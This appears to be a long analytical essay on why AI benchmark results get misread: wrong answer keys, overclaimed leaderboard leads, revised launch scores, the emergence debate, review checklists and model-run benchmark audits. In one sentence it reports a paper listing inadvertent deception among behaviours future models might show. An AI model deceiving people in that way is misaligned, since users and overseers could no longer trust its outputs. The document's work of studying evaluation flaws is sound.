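Giving people the same items works only as long as people can reliably solve them. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search, got 49 right. Its initial score was lower because its answers to several of those 49 did not match the key. Chandra and colleagues took these problems back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions.

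Coding tests that reject correct fixes cause the same kind of error. Such errors account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 8% of the answers in an answer key are wrong. A model that can solve half of the problems will fail 54% of the test, and wrong answers in the key will account for about one failure in 14. A model that can solve 98% will fail about 10%, and wrong answers in the key will account for four failures out of five. A strong model's failure is therefore a reason to check the question before drawing conclusions about the model.

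The test also caused several other failures in the same study. Two problems did not specify which of several conventions to use, and the answer key now accepts the ones the models chose. Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and gave no valid answer, though it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. Lawsen had alleged the same kind of failure on the Tower of Hanoi, and here the successful run serves as a control.

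A model's objection to a question is also unreliable evidence that the question is flawed. Without web search, Astra rejected two problems as impossible, but both had solutions. Testers need to check whether a puzzle can be solved before counting a refusal as a mistake or a correct objection.

Astra's one remaining failure with web search was on a problem that no model solved. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution plays on the wording of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise information, but they note that whoever sets such a problem knows something the solver does not.

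## Why the first readings were published and believed

Mistaken readings of test scores get published and believed for at least four reasons. Conferences reward striking results, companies use scores to sell models, researchers inherit methods that nobody has re-examined, and readers turn a narrow finding into a broad one. Historians can fairly easily document how a claim broadened as people repeated it, because the texts survive, but intent is much harder to show, because a convenient mistake and a deliberate misreading can look the same in print.

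### Rewards for striking results

Researchers were complaining about this before today's language models existed. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced a gain, adding mathematics to impress readers, and using terms such as "reading comprehension" for tests that measure something narrower.

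In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt offer what they call speculation about the causes of flawed papers. Researchers with strong results may feel free to argue carelessly. Reviewers may accept a flawed paper because rejecting it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The field had also grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers. Lipton had seen investors drawn to start-ups whose research got press coverage, but he and Steinhardt say they can't tell whether loose writing attracted investors or investors' interest encouraged loose writing.

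Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, found that the share of papers claiming "state-of-the-art" results in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Oh then compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and applied three checks to the model with the better average. Its average lead had to be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gap across tasks, it had to score higher on more than 60% of the tasks, and it had to keep its lead no matter which fifth of the tasks was removed.

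Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one of five tasks and loses by 2 points on each of the others. A leads by 2.4 points on average, about a quarter of the standard deviation, so it passes the first check. But it wins only one of the five tasks, and it loses its lead if that task is removed, so it fails the other two checks.

More than half of Oh's comparisons failed at least one of the three checks. The failure rate ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a set of forecasting tasks. It was 44% on LiveBench, another language-model benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, and the best two were only 0.07 points apart.

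Oh's analysis covers leaderboards, not the claims people made about them, so it doesn't show how many published claims were too strong. Oh writes that "publication pressure rewards bold claims", but gives no evidence that bold papers do better than cautious ones. An experiment could test this by sending reviewers the same results with either a bold or a modest abstract.

### Scores as advertising

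Companies have a more obvious reason to prefer high scores. Topping a leaderboard can help them win customers and sometimes hire researchers, as Forlini (2026) notes in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer. The developers had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

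Companies also presented the same test as a measure of different abilities. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work largely as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. The changing labels are good evidence for this, because the test's content gives no reason to rename it. The 63.2% is weaker evidence because the study includes models that produce images, audio and video, and companies with different products would need different tests even if none of them picked flattering ones. To show that a company hid bad results, someone would need the scores it left out. The researchers also say that companies increasingly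 use their own benchmarks, but a single year of announcements can't establish a trend.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates how such figures get published. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several numbers had changed within hours and some changed again by the next evening.

| Score in the announcement | First version | Later version | Next evening |
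|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of the ExploitBench security test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The changes to the hallucination and mathematics scores made Astra look better against its rivals, at least for a while, but other changes did not. Doubling Sol's security score made the older model look stronger, and two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health test. OpenAI said that scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, software and run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, described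 a less innocent possibility, "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

The pattern fits haste at least as well as deliberate intent. A company that only wanted flattering numbers would have had little reason to restore the worse hallucination rate, unless it was responding to questions from the press, and Forlini doesn't establish whether it was.

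A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.99%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort, and the second is close to ARC Prize's best result at any effort. OpenAI's rule of reporting the highest score at any effort explains the change. That rule always favours the company, but OpenAI disclosed it in the post.

The closest thing to testimony about intent is a statement by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's results. Meta had earlier, in 2025, denied reports that it inflated the model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. LeCun's statement is serious, but it concerns one model from one company.

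### Methods nobody re-examined

Many faulty measurements can be explained without assuming a motive. Wei and colleagues took most of their curves of emergent abilities from earlier papers, along with the metrics. Kosinski borrowed a test design from child psychology. Some reinforcement learning researchers used a chat template that lowered their models' starting scores.

Old methods are also convenient. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers see benchmarks as cheap and quick enough to run throughout a model's development. Changing the metric would prevent direct comparison with earlier results. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how researchers usually report only one or a few metrics, even where critics have shown that those metrics can mislead. For example, if 95% of a set of medical scans are healthy, a program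 that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but detects no disease.

Checking measurements brings little prestige. According to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), AI researchers value work on data less than work on models, and most efforts to improve benchmarks are reactions to flaws in existing work. Lipton and Steinhardt give two examples of the problems this neglect can hide. Melis and colleagues found that a network design from 1997, once properly tuned, beat newer designs whose inventors had credited their own innovations for the gains. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found that information retrieval papers kept using the same weak baselines, so a long series of reported improvements produced little overall progress. The reinforcement learning papers of 2025 also compared their results with low baselines.

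Companies may keep using a benchmark even after its faults are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's appearances in that year's announcements came after the estimate, and infer that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. But the test was new in 2025 and roughly half the year remained, so about half of its appearances would have come later anyway, and more if its use was growing. The criticism didn't stop companies from using the test, but it may have slowed its adoption.

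If neglect caused the errors, they should have hurt developers as well as helped them, and many did hurt them. Overly strict tests in SWE-bench and wrong answers in FrontierMath's answer key lowered the scores of companies that wanted higher ones.

Incentives can influence which errors survive even when nobody acts dishonestly. Suppose a team makes 100 measurement errors, 50 that raise its scores and 50 that lower them. It rechecks only disappointing results, and finds and corrects 25 of the errors that lowered its scores. Two-thirds of the remaining 75 errors then favour the team. Even a run of favourable errors is therefore not proof of intent.

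### How "emergent" became "unpredictable"

The emergence debate shows how people can read more into a finding than researchers claimed. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that scores on particular tasks stayed near the level of guessing in smaller models and rose in larger ones. They wrote that they were not claiming that an ability requires a specific scale, and that there were "few compelling explanations" for the pattern. They wrote that risks "could also emerge", and listed inadvertent deception among behaviours that might appear in future models.

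Twelve of the sixteen researchers worked at Google or DeepMind. Both were building ever larger models, and the researchers acknowledged in the paper that work on emergence encourages this, so the finding suited their employers. But they also raised the metric objection themselves, which suggests they did not intend to mislead.

In spring 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments and a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The survey had said that researchers could not predict a large model's score on a task, but the letter called the models themselves unpredictable, which suggests that nobody knows what they will do. The signatories may not have had the survey in mind, since there are other reasons to call a model unpredictable.

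Press retellings went further. Katharine Miller's 2023 article for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, described the fear that a bigger model might become a "potentially malevolent actor". The Austin ML Journal Club noted that Vice used the word "scary" in its headline about the theorised abilities.

Careful wording in a paper only partly prevents others from overstating its results. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2015 paper that restricted its claim of human-level performance to one image-classification task. Popular articles still described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities".

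### The mirage loses its question mark

The debunking was broadened in the same way, partly by the people who wrote it. Schaeffer and colleagues titled their paper with a question, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and wrote that earlier claims "might likely be a mirage". Elsewhere in the paper, they made the stronger claim that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities".

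Stanford HAI's headline turned the question in the paper's title into a statement. Schaeffer told Miller that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and Miller concluded that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. Schaeffer himself said that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

Neither conclusion follows from the paper, which fitted smooth curves to past results and didn't forecast new ones. Miller also wrote that 25 of 29 metrics revealed "continuous, linear growth". The version of the paper from later that month counts 39 metrics and finds that most showed no sign of a sudden jump, which doesn't mean they showed linear growth.

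The article came from the researchers' own university and quoted the first author, so it would be unfair to blame outside journalists for this. Quanta Magazine (2024) was more careful. It reported that "emergence vanishes" with a different measure, then immediately explained why other scientists disagreed.

On 11 December 2023 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper one of two outstanding papers in its main track. The award made the paper's conclusion look more settled than it was. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) reprinted the abstract but gave no reasons for the choice. The award is evidence that a committee of six admired the paper, but not that they accepted its strongest claim. In 2024 Du and colleagues reported a threshold that still appeared under a continuous metric, and a survey, *Emergent Abilities in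 Large Language Models* (2025), still has a section headed "Do emergent abilities really exist?"

### What sceptics stand to gain

The prize also shows that the field rewards refuting a striking claim as well as making one. A refutation can take much less work than the study it criticises, because showing one serious flaw is enough. Lawsen's reply to Apple's puzzle study appeared within days, and its first version contained a serious error.

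Refutations can also spread quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote on Schaeffer's website that they had meant to keep their 2023 preprint quiet for a couple of weeks, but "the cat is out of the bag". Stanford HAI's article appeared ten days after the preprint. This one case doesn't establish that refutations generally spread faster than the claims they refute. The 2022 claim had spread widely enough that its vocabulary appeared in an open letter.

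Readers also exaggerate criticism of benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model had often failed and found that 59.4% of them were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed.

The same article raises a "possible strategic angle". A contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models, so a company might gain by retiring it. This is The Decoder's inference, and the article offers no evidence that it was OpenAI's motive. The audit also embarrassed OpenAI, because GPT-5.2 was one of the models that could recall published fixes. Five months later the company withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended. However, OpenAI was also building private tests,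 and a company that discredits public tests while developing private ones gains some control over how people judge its models.

A critic's motive matters little when outsiders can check the finding. Anyone can read the pylint test that requires a function name the task description doesn't mention, and the test is faulty no matter who benefits from pointing that out. Motive matters more when the critic keeps the evidence private, as OpenAI did with its verdicts on individual tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The Cohere researchers who criticised Chatbot Arena had a commercial interest, which was a reason to examine their simulation closely, but their experiment with identical models did not depend on trusting them.

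### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an October 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine presents him as thinking that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress anyway.

The best example in his favour is ImageNet, an image-classification contest that a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the winners had combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. The explanation for the win was partly wrong, but the win was real, and researchers were right to follow it up because a benchmark can show which method is better even when nobody knows why.

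Faulty scoring can also leave rankings mostly unchanged, as it did on FrontierMath. Gains on a flawed test can be real, as they mostly were on GSM8K.

These arguments depend on a shared test and a clear lead, but recent comparisons often lack one or both. Most benchmarks companies highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements. The leaders on MMLU were 0.07 points apart. Contamination may also help one model more than another, which would make the ranking wrong as well as the scores.

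The historical claim, that benchmarks caused the progress, is harder to test because computing power and data grew enormously over the same decades, and no comparable field went without benchmarks. Oh also grants that public benchmarks accelerated progress, but doesn't measure by how much.

Quanta Magazine's other example is an awkward fit for the claim that benchmarks drive progress. In 1987, a US defence agency's speech-recognition benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. According to the magazine, this helped bring on 25 years of low interest and scarce funding. The benchmark arguably still helped the field by exposing weak methods and pointing to better ones. But if a boom and a slump both count as evidence that benchmarks drive progress, it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

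Lipton and Steinhardt answer a cruder version of the defence, that nobody should interfere with a successful field. They argue that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful experiments, so the looser habits resulted from the success rather than causing it. They accept that complete experiments on the 2012 network might not have been worth the delay.

Hardt's argument best supports using benchmarks to choose between methods. It supports the failed capability claims much less, because most of them were about more than how models ranked. GPT-3.5 did outscore earlier models on Kosinski's stories, but that did not establish that it could track what Sam believed about the popcorn.

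## What reviewers could have checked

Many of the mistaken interpretations reached the public before any reviewer had approved them. AI researchers usually post a paper as a preprint while a journal or conference is still considering it, and companies announce scores in posts that nobody outside the company reviews.

### Who reviewed what

The claim about emergent abilities passed review. Wei and colleagues published their survey in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues posted their criticism the following spring. The reviewers could have learned of the metric problem from the survey itself, because Wei and colleagues discuss it there.

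SWE-bench also passed review, at the ICLR conference in 2024. That August, OpenAI rejected about two-thirds of the tasks it checked. A reviewer who closely read 20 of the 2,294 tasks would probably have noticed a problem of that size.

Review was slow in the theory-of-mind case. Kosinski posted his preprint in early 2023, and Ullman replied with altered stories within weeks. Kosinski revised the study on reviewers' advice, and the version with true-belief controls appeared in PNAS in October 2024, after people had argued about the first version for more than a year and a half.

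Other claims had no outside reviewers at first. OpenAI announced GPT-4's rank on the bar exam when it launched the model in March 2023. It also released SWE-bench Verified in a company post, and withdrew its support for the benchmark in another post 18 months later. The best-known criticism of Apple's puzzle study appeared online within days.

Early versions of the criticism also needed review. Lawsen and Ullman both had to correct theirs, and the largest drops reported on GSM1k were smaller in the conference version than in the preprint.

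Acceptance by a leading conference is little guarantee that a benchmark is sound. Bean and colleagues surveyed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences, and almost all had a weakness in how they defined, tested, scored or interpreted an ability. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. The survey didn't include unreviewed benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether those are worse.

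### One check for each case

For each main case, the table lists a check that would have exposed the problem. The $180,000 is the cost of GSM1k's annotators, and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Case | Check | Did the data exist then? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent arithmetic, 2022 | Rescore the saved answers with a metric that gives partial credit | Yes, but outsiders could get answers only from some of the models | A few hours |
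| Theory-of-mind stories, 2023 | Add versions in which the character's belief is true | No, but anyone could write them and run GPT-3.5 | A few days of writing |
| GPT-4's bar exam rank, 2023 | Estimate its rank among first-time candidates | Partly: averages and pass rates, but no official percentiles | A day or two |
| GSM8K scores, up to 2024 | Write a matching set of new problems | No | About $180,000 |
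| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026 | Read a sample of the tasks that models keep failing | Yes | A few days for ten tasks |
| Training gains shown only on Qwen, 2025 | Train with random rewards, then repeat on a second model family | Yes, the models were open | Several training runs on small models |
| Meta's rank on Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Ask how many private variants the company tested | Yes, but only Meta and Arena had the full record | One sentence from the company |
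| Apple's puzzle failures, 2025 | Check that each puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits the token limit | Yes | An hour or two |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Rerun the public games with the model's reasoning kept | Yes | One more test run |

Some of these checks need only the paper and publicly available material. Comparing the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution with the token limit takes one line of arithmetic. In River Crossing with six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions. A short program can search them all in seconds and show that no legal sequence of crossings gets everyone across.

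A reviewer of the reinforcement learning papers could have compared the untrained model's score with scores reported elsewhere. *Spurious Rewards* started from 49.4% on MATH-500, while other teams had measured about 64% for the same model. For a short test such as AIME 2024, a reviewer could also have calculated a standard error from just the score and the number of questions.

Reading the tasks that a model failed is also an efficient way to find flaws. Engineers found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had often failed. A reader who picked five of those tasks at random would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.406⁵) of including at least one flawed task. If the five tasks had come from the whole benchmark, the chance would have been about 59%, counting only the 82 flawed tasks that this audit found. The reader would still have had to notice the flaw, which OpenAI's reviewers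 had missed in 2024.

Other checks, such as repeating the training with new seeds as Mendi and Bent did, are realistic only for the researchers who ran the experiment. An unpaid reviewer won't retrain a model, even if the code and the model are public. But reviewers can ask for the extra runs, and can ask researchers to release all model outputs so that others can rescore them.

A third group of checks depends on private data. Outsiders cannot search GPT-4o's training data for GSM8K questions, count the variants that a company tested privately, or rescore answers that Google never released. A reviewer without this data can still object to the wording. Even if the questions leaked, a paper can accurately report that the model scored 93% on GSM8K, but it needs further evidence to say that the model can solve new grade-school problems.

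### Rules for reporting results

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items in eight groups that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Researchers who use it state which population their claim is about and justify their baselines and choice of metric. They also report uncertainty, explain how they kept test data out of training, and name the contexts where they do not expect the finding to hold. The subtitle of the 2024 version, published in *Science Advances*, replaces "reporting standards" with "recommendations".

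Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, such as a study of how well models can predict children's life outcomes. They exclude typical NeurIPS papers about new methods, because in those a model's performance "is often itself the claim". The checklist therefore doesn't cover many disputed capability claims. It arguably does cover Kosinski's study, which used a model's scores as evidence for a scientific claim about theory of mind.

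Bean and colleagues wrote their eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose representative questions.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

Each recommendation comes with specific tasks. For example, to measure only the intended ability, a developer should test separately whether models can produce the required answer format. Bean and colleagues suggest printing the completed checklist in an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item.

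Their own survey suggests that two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a paper complies with such a list. Two experts each coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

The third standard, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of agents and sets two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader accepts the result if and only if the agent solved the task. A third part of the paper's checklist covers reporting.

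One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is one of the easiest controls, and a reviewer could do it in an afternoon. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

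Ganhotra proposes a rule for people who publish rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, they would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part.

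Ganhotra wants the same for companies' private benchmarks. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Readers would learn more from a written trail, but they would still have to trust it unless an outside auditor saw the tasks.

General checklists can miss problems specific to one kind of study. For reinforcement learning, Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that includes equal numbers of attempts, repeated runs and a check for contamination. They also want researchers to report how often a model declines to answer. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained on worked reasoning left 102. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5% after training. The trained version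 could still get more right answers in total by guessing more often.

### Whether checklists change practice

Kapoor and colleagues cite Pineau and colleagues' finding that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to more than 75%.

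The rise is large for an optional request, but the comparison has no control group, so code sharing may have been increasing anyway. It is also one of the easiest practices for a checklist to change. Shared code lets outsiders find errors but does not stop researchers from making them.

Asking for materials at submission, as NeurIPS did, works much better than relying on promises to share them later. Gabelica and colleagues requested data for 1,792 biomedical papers whose researchers had said they would provide it on request, and 93% did not.

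The evidence on statistics is less encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues note that checklists like the NeurIPS one had become standard at several machine-learning conferences by 2023. But only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' survey, most of them recent, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The checklists may have influenced what researchers shared more than how they analysed their results.

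Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and reported that it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. This shows that the checklist can guide its developers to serious faults, but not that other teams would find them, or that a team filling in the form under deadline would look for them.

Other researchers have begun to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific benchmarks, goes through it part by part and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its own main gap, which is useful to readers. But the paper mostly matches the checklist to precautions the team had taken, so it is unclear whether the checklist changed the study or only how the team described it. A conference could find out by giving the checklist to a random half of its submitting teams,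 then having reviewers look for errors without knowing which teams received it.

### The hindsight objection

Naming the right check is easy once somebody has found the fault, so a fair judgement of the reviewers depends on what people knew and normally did at the time.

Many of the checks were already known. Gururangan and colleagues had published their one-sentence baseline in 2018. Akrami and colleagues showed in 2020 that test data leaking into training had inflated scores for filling in missing facts in databases. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues documented wrong labels in widely used test sets. Psychologists already had true-belief controls. The risk in repeated private testing was also known before 2025, since Lin, Campos and colleagues had warned in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022) that every submission to a leaderboard reveals something about its hidden test data.

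Few of these checks were routine. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) notes that the checklists of the time did not cover leakage between training and test data, so a reviewer who followed them in 2022 would not have asked about it. Error bars were textbook statistics, but a reviewer who insisted on them would have had to object to most benchmark papers.

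The objection is strongest for contamination. In 2022 nobody had a matched set of new problems to compare with GSM8K, and writing one cost more than most academic teams could spend on a single check. The objection is also fairly strong for SWE-bench, because only an experienced engineer who understands a project's code can judge whether its tests are too strict. It is weak for the unsolvable puzzles and for the bar exam, where the missing information was the comparison group. For theory of mind, Ullman showed that the check was feasible by running the missing control within weeks.

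Stricter rules would also have delayed sound results. Kapoor and colleagues describe a special issue of the journal *Socius* whose editors, Liu and Salganik, tried to reproduce every paper's results before publication. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had verified 7 of 12 papers. They published the other five with code and data. If the editors had required verification, those five would have waited longer or never appeared, although nobody had shown their results were wrong.

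The balance between bad results stopped and good results delayed depends on how many submitted results are unsound. Suppose a check catches three-quarters of unsound results and wrongly holds up a tenth of sound ones. If 80 of 100 results are sound, it stops 15 bad results and delays 8 good ones. If 95 are sound, it stops about 4 and delays 9 or 10. The famous failures can't be used to tell which case is more realistic, because people remember them for having failed.

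Many of the failed claims were partly right. GPT-4 did pass the bar exam, larger models could do sums that smaller ones couldn't, and training on correct rewards did help. A rule that blocked publication until every question had an answer would have delayed these findings too. Delay also makes results dated. Kosinski's final design was much better than his first, but when it appeared in PNAS, the version of GPT-4 it tested was 16 months old.

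Reviewers could have asked for an extra number or a narrower claim without creating much work. An error bar takes minutes to add and doesn't delay publication. It makes more sense to require more laborious checks for a strong claim than for publishing at all. For example, OpenAI could have announced that GPT-4 passed the bar exam and left out the percentile until somebody had worked out the right comparison.

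### Audits by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of reading every task in a benchmark, which used to be slow and expensive. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that prompts a model to find contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. Five models audited 50 bioinformatics tasks in under 12 minutes for $14.38.

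The BenchGuard audit also covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that the benchmark's developers and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. BenchGuard helped find 12 defects, and the developers confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions required drugs to be written in a chemical notation, but the grader checked for ordinary drug names, so an answer that followed the instructions would fail.

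Human experts had already corrected 24 separate problems in the bioinformatics tasks. The five models together identified 20 of them exactly, and the best single model identified 13. The corrections came from Phylo, a company that employs four of the six researchers, although the researchers say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

The models produced 383 findings in total, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Sorting the findings that did not match an expert correction took a person less than an hour. Human judgement is now probably the larger part of the cost, but an hour for 50 tasks is far less time than several engineers would need to read each task.

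A much larger audit suggests how common faults are. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. AI companies cite some of these benchmarks when they launch models, and the others came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Claude reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was about 13% in mathematics and 42% in both safety and medicine.

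People then checked 56 of the major faults by hand and fully agreed with 73%. If the same share held everywhere and each flagged task had one reported fault, the true figure would be about 19% of tasks. It could be higher, because many tasks had several reported faults and the auditor must have missed others. These 56 came from only 12 of the better-known benchmarks, so nobody knows whether the auditor was as accurate on the rest.

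The auditor did well at finding some faults that people had found independently. Without searching the web, it flagged the pylint and sympy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of bad tests in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.7 came out two months after OpenAI's post, so it is unlikely to have seen the post in training. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, the auditor fully identified 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had set out to fix.

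The auditor was less consistent between its two modes. In one mode it read only the task, and in the other it also read records of agents attempting the task. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with the records also counted as major without them. The records contain real evidence of faults, such as a missing program that stops every agent. But they also show which tasks agents failed, so the auditor could mistake a hard task for a broken one. Removing hard but valid tasks would also raise scores. This could explain part of the 9.9% rise in SWE-bench Verified scores that Wang and colleagues report after removing flagged tasks. They describe a statistical test against this explanation.

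In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that its engineers were more likely than its AI agents to call a task broken, which gives some reassurance that AI auditors don't flag too much. The engineers and agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. OpenAI concludes that flaws are easier to detect than they were "even a short time ago". Reviewers in 2023 had no comparable tool, so missing such flaws is harder to excuse in 2026.

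Finding a fault in a benchmark does not guarantee that it gets fixed. In the discussion of the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one participant says they audited the whole benchmark, judged 15 to 24% of its tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the project but got no reply. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers, by contrast, proposed corrections to 22 of its tasks.
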